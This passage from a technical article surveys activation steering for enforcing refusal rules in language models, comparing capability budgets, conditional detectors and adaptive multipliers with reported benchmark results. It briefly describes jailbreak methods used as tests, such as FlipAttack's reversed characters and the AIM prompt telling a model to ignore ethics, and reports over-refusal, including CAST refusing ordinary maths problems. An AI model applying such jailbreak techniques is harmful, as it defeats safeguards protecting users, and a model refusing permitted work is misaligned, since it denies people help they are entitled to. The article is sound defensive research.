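where d is the number of dimensions and k is a single dial for the whole model. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, √d = 64, so at k = 1 each push is 1/64 of the length of the stream, or η ≈ 0.016. That sounds tiny, but the author steered from 40% to 90% of the way through the model, which is about 16 layers out of 32. If the pushes all point the same way, they can add up to as much as 16/64 = 0.25 of the stream's length.

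The author tested this on harmful requests from two collections, HarmBench and ClearHarm, and used another language model to judge the replies. At k = 1, the share of safe replies rose from 89.6% to 97.3% in a Qwen model and from 98.9% to 100% in a Gemma model. Llama and Mistral models, which started at 88.6% and 62.7%, also improved. All four models collapsed at k = 3.

Getting four different models onto roughly the same scale helps a developer decide where to start looking, but the developer still has to choose k. The √d comes from the typical overlap between an activation and a random direction, which gives no particular reason to think k = 1 is the right value for a refusal vector. The experiment also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

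Leaving out the √d would make the push far too large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that reads images and text, rejects using the full length of the residual stream as its unit for this reason. The stream's average length is 244 to 391 at the steered layers, while the differences between group means have lengths of 33 to 59. One full unit would therefore push the model about seven times as far as any of these differences. A developer can make the same comparison for any vector in a few minutes, before generating any steered replies.

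The length of a model's activation vectors also helps set the range of multipliers to search. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tries multipliers up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller at the steered layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where 1 means the added vector is as long as the steered token's own vector.

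### Setting a limit on damage

In a constrained search, the developer sets the acceptable damage in advance and then looks for the strongest effect within that limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a similar approach on theoretical grounds. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) steer selected attention heads with a method called *LocUS*, and they allow a multiplier only if perplexity on validation data at most doubles and MMLU accuracy stays above 99% of its unsteered value. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the chosen setting cut the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9 and left MMLU almost unchanged, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4, close to the limit. A search that rewards only the behaviour can push the damage up to the limit, so the limit should be a loss that the developer would actually accept.

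Raj gives this approach its most thorough test. The study covers four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Every test question for a behaviour has two possible answers, and the behaviour score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. For each model and behaviour, Raj proceeds as follows:

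1. Steer at every layer with α = 1 and α = −1, and find the layer where the two scores differ most.
2. At that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all, try nine multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Keep the layer where the best gain upwards and the best gain downwards have the largest sum.
3. At the chosen layer, measure accuracy at each multiplier on MMLU, on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and on HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of a short text).
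4. Set a capability budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Discard every multiplier that may have cost more than this on any of the three benchmarks, and keep the one with the largest behavioural gain among the rest. α = 0 is always allowed.
5. Freeze the layer and the multiplier, then test them on new behaviour questions and new benchmark questions. A failure counts as a failure and does not reopen the search.

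In step 4, "may have cost" refers to a confidence bound. Suppose steering changes 45 of 1,500 MMLU answers from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 15 questions, or 1 point, but a different set of 1,500 questions would have given a slightly different figure. Raj estimates this uncertainty by resampling the questions 10,000 times and uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Here that would be about −2.1 points, so the setting fits the 3-point budget but not the 1-point budget.

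This rule is cautious, and extremely so with a 1-point limit. If 37 answers had changed from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right, accuracy would be unchanged, but the lower bound would be about −1.1 points and the setting would still fail.

Here is a worked example, with invented numbers, of selecting the multiplier for a refusal vector at its chosen layer. The benchmark columns give the lower bounds on the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

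| α | Gain in refusal score | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 9 | −2.1 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.4 |
| 2 | 12 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −7.5 |

With a budget of 1 point, only α = 0 and α = 0.5 qualify, so the choice is 0.5, with a gain of 4 points. With a budget of 3 points, α = 1 also qualifies and is chosen, with a gain of 9 points. α = 1.5 does not qualify at 3 points because its MMLU and HellaSwag bounds exceed the budget, although its ARC-Challenge bound does not. It does qualify at 5 points. α = 2 does not qualify under any of these budgets, and its gain is smaller anyway.

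Suppose the developer freezes α = 1 and the HellaSwag bound on new questions is −3.3. The setting fails the 3-point budget. If the developer then switched to α = 0.5, the new questions would become part of the search, and the developer would need another set of questions to test the new choice.

Fixing the layer first keeps the search small, but it can miss good settings. For example, a neighbouring layer with a slightly smaller effect but much less damage would never reach step 3.

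### How the frozen settings did on new questions

The behavioural gains held up on the test questions. Across 109 nonzero settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two. Raj had between 68 and 300 validation questions per behaviour and only a few dozen settings to choose from in each direction, so a setting was less likely to score best by chance than in a search with 110 settings and 50 questions.

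The selected multipliers did less well on capabilities. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 selections at each budget. The table shows how many selections used any steering, and how many of those passed both tests on new questions.

| Budget | Settings with steering | Passed both tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

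At the 1-point budget, the procedure chose α = 0 in 32 of 56 cases. Of the 24 settings it chose in the other cases, 23 kept a behavioural gain but only 9 passed on capabilities, so a developer who insisted on 1 point would have had a confirmed steering setting in just 9 of the 56 cases. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 points added only three more confirmed settings, and passing at 5 points means less because the setting is allowed to do more damage.

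The low figure at 1 point doesn't show that most of those settings were harmful. A setting that barely passed on the first set of questions has roughly an even chance of failing on a second set of the same size, even if its true effect equals the one measured on the first set. It can also fail on any of three benchmarks. Raj also notes that the conservative bounds may explain part of the result. More benchmark questions would narrow the bounds and make a 1-point budget more practical.

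The behavioural test, by contrast, is easy to pass because it requires only that the gain be reliably above zero. A vector that makes refusal only slightly more likely can pass.

Results varied between models, but each model has too few settings to support a ranking. Mistral did best at 1 point, with 4 of 5 settings passing, and worst at 3 points, with 8 of 14. The benchmark with the largest drop was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag in the other three models, so a developer who tracked only one of them would have missed some of the damage.

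### Checking that the gain comes from the vector

Adding any large vector to a model's activations might change its answers, so Raj compared each fixed setting with three kinds of control vector, 20 of each. The average gain for each kind was close to zero.

Random vectors of the same length are the simplest control. The real vector beat nearly all of them in 105 of the 109 settings. But a random direction may disturb the model less than a learned one of equal length, so Raj also adjusted random vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The real vector still had a clear advantage in 92 settings.

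The third control used the same examples as the real vector, but swapped the labels "shows the behaviour" and "does not" in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. The real vector stood out in only 79 of the 109 settings, and in about half of the Llama 3.1 settings, probably because the swaps rarely cancel the true direction completely. A little of it remains, forwards or backwards, and rescaling the shuffled vector to full length magnifies it. A single shuffled vector can therefore steer noticeably in either direction, even though the average effect of shuffled vectors is zero. Overall, the controls are good evidence that the gains depend on what the examples mean, but they don't show whether the gains are large enough to be useful.

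### Damage that the budget did not cover

Raj then tested the settings from the 3-point budget on two tasks not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K (school math problems) fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) rose by 6.63%.

The GSM8K figure is rough, because the test had only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. A likely reason for the average loss of 10 points under a 3-point budget is the task format. In GSM8K the model writes out its working and the vector affects every token, whereas a multiple-choice benchmark depends only on which of a few given answers the model prefers. If steering added a 1% chance of error to each of ten steps, about 10% of otherwise correct solutions would fail.

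Perplexity tended to rise with relative strength η (rank correlation 0.82), so when two settings give similar gains, the one with the smaller η is the safer choice. A developer whose users need mathematics, code or long documents should include such tasks in the budget from the start.

### From multiple choice to written replies

A test with written replies produced the most worrying result for safety rules. Raj gave the four models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again with the settings from the 3-point budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, with no information about whether the model was steered.

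| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but it increased hallucination whether the multiplier was positive or negative. The refusal vector could weaken refusals, but adding it with a positive multiplier, as a developer would for a safety rule, gave a slightly lower score than no steering.

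A difference of 0.11 on about 90 prompts could easily be noise, so this is not good evidence that the vector made the models refuse less. But the test found no increase in refusals, even though a careful procedure had selected these settings because they made the refusing answer more likely.

Part of the explanation may be that the multiple-choice score measures the probability a model assigns to an answer. If steering raises the probability of the refusing answer from 0.60 to 0.72, the score improves by 12 points, but a model that always picks the more likely answer would still pick the same one. In the open-ended test, the models always chose the most probable next token, so steering would not have changed the text unless it changed which token was most probable.

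The models may also have had little room to refuse more. Panickssery and colleagues saw an early hint of this in Llama 2 13B. When a prompt already asked the model to refuse, the refusing answer had an average probability of 0.95, and adding the refusal vector lowered that probability to 0.92.

Some of the drop may be harmless. When asked how to avoid paying taxes, the unsteered Llama 3.1 declined. With the refusal vector added, it declined to give advice on avoiding taxes but offered to explain tax law. A judge could fairly score the second response as a weaker refusal, though many developers would prefer it. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so it is hard to know how often this happened.

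Written replies also showed failures that cannot appear when the model only chooses between two answers. In Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 replies steered away from refusal and 5 of the 24 steered towards hallucination did not finish within the limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj left these prompts out of the scoring to keep the comparisons matched, so the averages in the table omit the worst failures.

By contrast, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) concludes that findings from multiple-choice questions do carry over, because difference-of-means vectors were the best or second-best method in both formats. But this result concerns the ranking of methods, and it rests on the difference between scores at α = 1 and α = −1. Raj's refusal vector also works by this measure, since it scored 2.51 at α = 1 and 2.25 at α = −1. Testing whether a vector makes the model refuse more than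 it already does requires a comparison with α = 0.

Hundia and colleagues obtained much larger effects in written replies by also building the vectors from written replies. They instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, then removed the instruction and averaged the activations over the whole reply. They also chose α on written replies, and accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 replies were at least somewhat fluent, since a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best settings raised corrigibility in Gemma 2 9B from 0.59 to 0.97 and hallucination from 0.28 to 1.00. Survival instinct in a Qwen model rose only from 0.39 to 0.45.

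This suggests that the problem comes from building and tuning vectors on answer letters, and that steering can work in open-ended text. The comparison with Raj is loose because Hundia and colleagues allowed multipliers up to 10 and set no capability budget, so some of their larger effects may come from stronger steering. They also did not test refusal.

Multiple-choice questions may still be good enough for choosing the layer. In tests by Hundia and colleagues, the ranking by d′ worked in both formats, although it was unreliable for vectors built from only the last token of a reply. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models to respond appropriately to ambiguous questions about images, uses vectors from multiple-choice questions to find the layers and then tunes α on the models' written answers. This reduces the compute needed for most of the search and bases the choice of multiplier on the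 kind of text that users will see.

### What a refusal rule would need in addition

Raj's procedure has no separate limit on over-refusal, and its three benchmarks compare ready-made answers, so the model has no chance to refuse. The natural remedy is to add a set of harmless requests as a fourth protected test.

Such a test needs many prompts. Suppose steering makes the model refuse 5 out of 250 harmless requests that it used to answer, an increase of 2 percentage points. The upper confidence bound on the increase would be about 3.7 points, so this setting would fail a 3-point budget. With 1,500 prompts and the same rate of new refusals, the bound would be about 2.7 points, and the setting would pass.

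The multipliers will not transfer to other models. Raj tested only CAA vectors, and only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were all at least two years old by late 2026. The same procedure can be used on a larger model, but it may select quite different settings, and the budget at which most of them hold up may also be quite different.

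## Tests of steering only where a rule applies

A constant steering vector raises over-refusal along with adherence, so conditional steering adds the vector only when a test of the model's activations indicates that the rule applies. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model refused 98% of harmful prompts and 92% of harmless ones with constant steering, compared with 83% and 2% with conditional steering.

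### A condition vector and a threshold

Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary refusal vector, and the condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as harmful ones. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many everyday instructions, and average the activations over the tokens of each prompt. At each layer, c is the direction along which these averages vary most, which should be the direction that separates the two groups.
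2. Try the layers in the first half of the model with many thresholds θ, and keep the combination that best separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones.
3. When a user sends a prompt, project the activation h at the chosen layer onto c, and compute the cosine of the angle between h and its projection. This measures how closely h lies along c.
4. If the cosine is on the harmful side of θ, add αv at several later layers throughout the reply. Otherwise add nothing.

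In Hermes 2 Pro, the software tests the prompt at layer 7 and treats it as harmful if the cosine is below the threshold θ = 0.048. If so, it adds the refusal vector at nine layers between 15 and 24, with a multiplier of α = 1.7. Lee and colleagues found θ by automatic search but chose α by hand, and α ranged from 1.1 in one model to 26 in another.

They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new everyday instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

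| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, constant | Harmful, conditional | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, constant | Harmless, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| OLMo 7B | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |
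| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the detector works. Suppose it fires on a share d of harmful prompts, and that this has nothing to do with whether the model would have refused them anyway. Then

conditional refusal rate = d × (rate with constant steering) + (1 − d) × (rate without steering)

For Hermes, 0.83 = 0.98d + 0.19(1 − d), where d is the share of harmful prompts the detector catches, which gives d ≈ 0.81. Estimates of d for the other small models range from 0.76 to 0.83, so the detector misses roughly a fifth of harmful prompts. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives false alarm rates from under 1% to 7%.

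A larger multiplier can't make up for the harmful prompts that the detector misses. Even if steering made Hermes refuse every prompt on which the detector fires, the model would still refuse only about 85% of harmful prompts, because the rest are not steered. But an α that causes 92% over-refusal when applied to every prompt is tolerable if the detector limits it to only 1 or 2% of harmless requests.

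Qwen 1.5 32B unexpectedly refused more harmful prompts with conditional steering than with constant steering. Both methods add the same vector with the same α, so constant steering must have stopped the model from refusing some prompts that it refused without steering.

Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, constant steering would make Hermes refuse 79 more harmful ones and about 9,000 more harmless ones than it would without steering. Conditional steering would make it refuse 64 more harmful ones and about 140 more harmless ones. This is much better, though most of the additional refusals are still mistakes. The search for θ used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a developer with mostly harmless traffic would probably want a stricter threshold.

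The real results may be somewhat worse than reported. The refusal grader combined a trained classifier with a list of words that included "harm", "illegal" and "violence", so it could count a harmful answer with a warning as a refusal. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and few would have triggered any detector.

### Rules built from several conditions

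Lee and colleagues also wrote rules about particular subjects, such as "if hate speech or adult content, then refuse". Each subject has its own condition vector and threshold, and the software adds the refusal vector if any of the conditions holds. To build the condition vectors, they had a language model rewrite 1,200 everyday instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime or health. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" in the crime version. Because the sentence structures match, a condition vector is less likely to represent style instead of subject.

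Reversing the comparison with θ gives a rule such as "if the request is not about health, then refuse", which would keep a health assistant on topic. These rules also made the model refuse requests about subjects absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. They worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because requests for legal opinions are more similar to other requests.

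When a rule joins conditions with "or", their false alarms add up. Ten conditions that each fire wrongly on 2% of harmless requests would together affect up to 20% of them, or 18% if the errors are independent. Joining conditions with "and" cuts false alarms but adds misses, because the detector has to recognise every condition.

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) write rules by using "and", "or" and "not" to combine small units of behaviour, such as making a threat or telling someone to click on a link. A rule against phishing, for example, requires a refusal if the model is creating content and that content directs the reader to click, grant access or supply personal information. A newsletter doesn't break this rule unless it contains one of those directions. A classifier uses the activations at each token to estimate which units are present, and the software checks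 the rule against all the units found so far in the conversation.

In a comparison of activation types, the classifier detected the units 95.5% of the time on average from attention outputs and 82.3% from MLP outputs. These figures are for single units, so they don't give the error rate of a complete rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. Their system could respond to a violation by stopping the model, replacing its answer or steering it, but they leave those responses to existing methods. Their work therefore provides no evidence about which multiplier to use after a rule detects a violation.

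Access rules depend on who is asking, and the text of a request may not show that. A company's login system already identifies the user, so ordinary software could turn the steering vector on or off without a detector.

### A matrix that leaves harmless activations alone

CAST makes a yes-or-no decision and then adds a fixed vector. AlphaSteer, which Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, introduced, computes the vector from the activation itself by multiplying it by a matrix Δ:

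h ← h + λΔh

Here λ serves the same purpose as the multiplier α. Sheng and colleagues train Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

A two-dimensional example shows how one matrix can do both. Suppose every harmless request has an activation on the horizontal axis, such as (3, 0) or (5, 0), and a typical harmful request has the activation (4, 2). The vertical direction is then the null space of the harmless activations, meaning that none of them extends along it at all. Let r = (1, 3). The matrix is built in two steps:

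1. Discard the horizontal part of the activation. This turns (5, 0) into (0, 0) and (4, 2) into (0, 2).
2. Map (0, 2) to r, and scale everything else on the vertical axis in proportion.

Together these steps map any activation (x, y) to (0.5y, 1.5y). The harmless activation (5, 0) gets no push at any λ, and the harmful activation (4, 2) gets a push of λr. But an unusual harmless request with the activation (5, 0.4) gets a push of 0.2λr, which grows with λ.

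Harmless activations in a real model extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so an exact null space would be of little use. Sheng and colleagues ran the models on about 14,000 harmless prompts and ranked the directions by how far the activations extended along them. They treated the lowest 60% as the null space, then used 2,000 harmful prompts to fit the second step by regression. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 4% of the squared length of new harmless activations fell inside this approximate null space. This is 8 to 20% of their length, so steering can still affect them somewhat.

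The researchers disguised 100 harmful questions with each of seven jailbreak methods. They also tested harmless prompts from XSTest and mathematics problems from GSM8K. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Steering | Attacks refused | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 92% | 81% |
| Constant refusal vector | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| CAST | 83% | 90% | 0% |
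| AlphaSteer | 93% | 91% | 84% |

With AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5 7B refused 97% of attacks, up from 21%, and Gemma 2 9B refused 98%, up from 25%. None of the seven attack methods appeared in the training data. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered fell by less than 3 percentage points.

The good balance between adherence and over-refusal depends on the amount of harmless training data and the proportion of directions that the developer assigns to the null space. With 3,000 harmless training prompts instead of 14,000, Llama answered only 58% of the harmless XSTest prompts. When Sheng and colleagues raised the proportion of directions from 60% to 99%, Llama refused 99% of attacks, but it answered only 78% of the harmless XSTest prompts and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 33%. Developers therefore still face a trade-off between adherence and over-refusal, now when they choose the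 size of the null space.

The multiplier still matters, because some attacks require a much larger one than others. FlipAttack disguises a harmful request by reversing characters or words. Against one version of it, Llama refused no requests at λ = 0.4, 18% at λ = 0.45 and 84% at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, it already refused 99% of requests from another attack, AdvPrompter. A multiplier tuned only on attacks that are easy to stop could therefore be far too small for harder ones.

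### One vector for each kind of harm

A single refusal vector produces the same kind of response to every harmful request, but some developers want a safe answer that stays on the subject. For example, a character in a crime-themed game can't keep apologising and refusing to talk about crime. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with SafeSteer, which uses a separate vector for each category of harm. Each vector is computed from the difference between average activations on safe and unsafe text. When asked for insults for someone pale, the steered model suggested telling a pale friend to go outside and get some sunlight.

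In Llama 3 8B, SafeSteer reduced unsafe replies in three categories from 80–93% to zero. Average coherence, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4, fell from about 2.8 to 1.8, so some replies may have been safe only because they made little sense. When the researchers built the vectors using everyday instructions as the safe text, instead of harmless questions on related subjects, unsafe replies stayed at zero and average coherence hardly changed. In Llama 2 7B, vectors built with the related questions still left 55–65% of replies unsafe.

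SafeSteer has vectors for different harms but no detector to choose between them. Ghosh and colleagues tested each vector on harmful prompts from its own category, so the tests don't show how the vectors affect harmless requests. They say the method isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

Adding all the vectors at once would avoid the choice, but it changes the strength of steering. Seven vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 between each pair have a sum of length √(7 + 42 × 0.8) ≈ 6.4. If a developer had tested each vector at a relative strength η of 0.1, their sum would have η ≈ 0.64. Dividing the sum by seven prevents this increase but can weaken the effect of the relevant vector. If the vectors are perpendicular, a privacy request is steered along the privacy vector only a seventh as strongly as it would be by that vector alone.

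Wang and colleagues propose CAM-Steer for requests that involve several harms. It weights each steering vector by an estimated risk. For each of seven categories, the method compares the activation at the end of the prompt with the average safe activation and the average unsafe one. The risk is 0 if the activation looks no more unsafe than the 95th percentile of safe prompts, and rises to 1 at the median unsafe prompt. The method then rotates the activation towards the weighted sum of the vectors. The risks also determine the size of the rotation, which is smaller in doubtful cases.

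On prompts that combined two to five harms, CAM-Steer raised the rate of safe responses from 76% to 88% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 83% to 89% in Qwen3 8B and from 96% to 97% in Gemma 2 9B. Constant CAA steering reached 86% in Llama, but it lowered the XSTest score for harmless prompts from 94.5% to 85%, while CAM-Steer scored 96%.

The weighting itself made little difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests on their main set of harmful prompts, sampled by category, giving all seven vectors equal weight lowered the rate of safe responses by 1 to 3 points, and using only the highest-risk vector lowered it by 0.2 to 2 points. The vectors probably overlap a good deal because all seven come from the same set of safe examples, so even poorly chosen weights would steer the model in roughly the right direction.

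Replacing the rotation with addition seemed to matter much more, with a loss of 9 points in Llama. But the added vector was often too short for a fair comparison. For a rotation of 150 degrees, which Wang and colleagues allow in Qwen, the added vector is half as long as the activation (sin 150° = 0.5) and turns it by only 27 degrees. When they made the added vector as long as the distance that the rotation covers, addition's disadvantage shrank to between 0.4 and 2.4 points, so most of the apparent benefit of rotation came from changing the activation by a larger amount.

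### Reducing refusals that the model already makes

A detector can also help a model that refuses too much even without steering. Llama 2 7B Chat declined to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, on the grounds that it could not assist in harming any living thing, "including lights in a room". *SCANS*, by Cao, Yang and Zhao, steers harmless requests like this one away from refusal and harmful ones towards it.

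The detector appends a positive word such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of that word. Agreeing to a harmful request is itself harmful, so the change should differ between harmful and harmless requests. The software computes the cosine similarity between this change and the average change for known harmful requests. If the similarity is below a threshold, the software subtracts αv at the middle layers. Otherwise, it adds αv.

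Across two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models, SCANS lowered the average refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 32.5% to 7.8%. On OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions containing harmful-sounding words, the rate fell by 26.3 percentage points, from about 28% to under 2%.

Adherence fell somewhat, with average refusal of the unsafe XSTest prompts dropping from 96% to 93%. Llama 2 7B Chat had refused all 200 of these prompts but answered 13 when steered. When CAST misses a harmful request, it leaves the model's existing tendency to refuse unchanged. SCANS instead subtracts the refusal vector, so a miss can turn a correct refusal into a harmful answer, and a larger α makes this more likely.

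### When the detector meets unfamiliar requests

CAST scored 0% on GSM8K, which shows that a detector can fail badly outside the data used to set it up. It also scored 0% on the harder MATH problems in all three models that Sheng and colleagues tested. In Llama, they found that most of the mathematics problems had cosines on the harmful side of the threshold, so CAST added the refusal vector and the model declined to solve them. Llama with CAST still answered 90% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so a developer who relied on XSTest to measure over-refusal would have missed the problem.

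AlphaSteer didn't fail in this way, even when Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from its harmless training data. Llama solved 84% of the GSM8K problems and Qwen solved 91%, compared with 95% when the data included mathematics. The other harmless prompts apparently covered most of the directions found in mathematical activations. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one subject, and a developer can't know in advance which others a training set leaves uncovered.

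Detectors can also miss entire types of attack. ReNeLLM disguises harmful requests as tasks such as editing a table. Qwen2.5 7B refused 4% of these requests without steering and all of them with CAST. But with CAST it refused only 25% of requests that used AIM, a prompt telling the model to ignore ethics, which was no better than without steering. The refusal vector and multiplier were the same in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that the detector missed the AIM requests.

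Wang and colleagues set CAM-Steer's detector so that each category would wrongly flag about 5% of safe prompts, and the measured average was 5.6%. On six benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the detector triggered steering on none of the prompts in Qwen, 3.8% in Llama and 16.2% in Gemma. Gemma's scores did not fall, because most of the mistaken steering was weak. A yes-or-no detector with the same false alarm rate would have applied the full vector to about one in six of Gemma's prompts.

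The detector was only moderately good at telling one harm from another. Given one prompt that involved a particular harm and one that did not, it gave the first a higher risk for that harm 74 to 86% of the time, depending on the category and averaged across the three models. A random detector would do so half the time. This may be good enough when the vectors overlap, but it would be a weak basis for a rule that forbids one subject and allows a closely related one.

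Wang and colleagues also retested the earlier methods and got much less favourable results. On jailbreaks in Qwen3 8B, the unsteered model responded safely 76% of the time, compared with 68% for CAST, 62% for AlphaSteer and 82% for CAM-Steer. Sheng and colleagues used other models and a different judge, so this doesn't overturn their results. CAM-Steer also had vectors built for the seven attack families in the test, while AlphaSteer is meant to work on unseen attacks. But AlphaSteer's 62% is too far below its earlier 97% to assume that the higher figure will hold on a new model without testing it there.

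Missed detections alone can't explain the drop to 68% or 62%, because the rate would stay at the unsteered 76% if a detector never fired. Steering must have weakened some refusals that the model would otherwise have made, as constant steering did in Qwen 1.5 32B. The same happened with CAST on Llama prompts with several harms, where safe responses fell from 76% to 59%. A developer who adds a condition therefore still has to check that the chosen multiplier makes the model more likely to refuse the harmful requests that trigger the condition.

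## Methods that adjust the strength to the input or token

An on-off condition determines whether to steer, but every request that triggers it is steered with the same strength. Adaptive methods calculate the strength from the activations, for each request or even each token. One reason to try this is the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which predicts that the best multiplier depends on the prompt.

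Adapting the multiplier to each request could produce a combination of refusal rates that no fixed multiplier can. In the worked example based on that analysis, α = 2 gave refusal rates of 96% for a disguised harmful request and 36% for a harmless one. A rule that kept α = 2 for the harmful request but used α = 0.2 for the harmless one would lower the harmless request's refusal rate to 1.5%. If the rule misclassified the harmful request and used α = 0.2 for it too, the model would refuse it only 39% of the time. The benefit therefore depends on how accurately the rule can determine from the activations which multiplier each request needs.

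### Setting a position instead of adding a push

The simplest thing to read is how far an activation already extends along the steering vector. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* uses this in a method called affine concept editing (ACE), which removes the component already present, puts back a standard amount and then adds αv:

h ← h − proj(h) + proj(m⁻) + αv

Here m⁻ is the average activation on harmless requests, m⁺ is the average on harmful ones, v = m⁺ − m⁻, and proj(x) is the part of x that lies along v. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, which here is proj(m⁻) and serves as the zero point.

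Suppose the average position along the vector is 2 for harmless requests and 6 for harmful ones, so v has length 4. The table shows where four requests end up.

| Request | Unsteered | Addition, α = 1 | ACE, α = 0 | ACE, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless but alarmingly worded | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Disguised harmful | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Openly harmful | 7 | 11 | 2 | 6 |

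Addition moves every request by the same distance, which takes the openly harmful one to 11, far beyond the examples that produced the vector. ACE instead moves every request to the same position, which is set by α. An α of 0 matches an average harmless request, and an α of 1 matches an average harmful one.

The constant can affect whether the model still writes coherent text. Arditi and colleagues also studied directional ablation, which removes the component along v and so sets the position to 0. No request in the table starts near 0. In the ACE experiments, ablation made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, write strings of digits and fragments. The same model wrote coherent text with ACE at α = 0.

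In tests on ten models, α controlled refusal more uniformly in ACE than in CAA, though not perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts had nearly the same refusal rate at α = −0.5 and at α = 1.5, but not at α = 0 or α = 1, so even this standardised scale needs some adjustment. The researchers also chose the layer by reading the model's outputs, and steering at a poorly chosen layer had no effect or produced nonsense.

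For a safety rule, treating all requests alike is a serious drawback. At α = 1, Llama refused to list five things to keep in mind when considering a career change. At α = 0, it began to answer a request for a botnet, which it refuses without steering. ACE erases differences along the direction that shows how harmful a request looks, and the model needs those differences to apply the rule selectively. ACE makes more sense after a detector has established that the rule applies, when it can bring a request that starts at 3 and one that starts at 7 to the same level of refusal.

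### Fitting the multiplier to the request

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, use the position along the vector to set the multiplier, and add a separate estimate of harmfulness. Their rejection direction is the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average on harmful prompts that it answers. Their harmfulness direction compares harmless prompts that the model answers with harmful prompts that it answers, so that higher positions mean a more harmless request. With p₁ and p₂ for a prompt's positions along the two directions, the update is

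h ← h + α₁r + α₂c

α₁ = w₁p₁ + b₁

α₂ = w₂p₂ + b₂

where r pushes towards refusal and c towards compliance. The software applies this at every layer and token. To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered, steered each one with various multipliers, and recorded how much it took to produce a refusal. Prompts further from refusal needed more. They fitted the other line in the same way, using harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, and then adjusted both lines with a grid search on validation data that included some jailbreaks.

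These are averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts | p₁ | α₁ | p₂ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN attack | −75 | 0.22 | −17 | 0.03 |
| GCG attack | −26 | 0.08 | −17 | 0.01 |
| Harmless, from XSTest | −41 | 0.08 | 18 | 0.32 |
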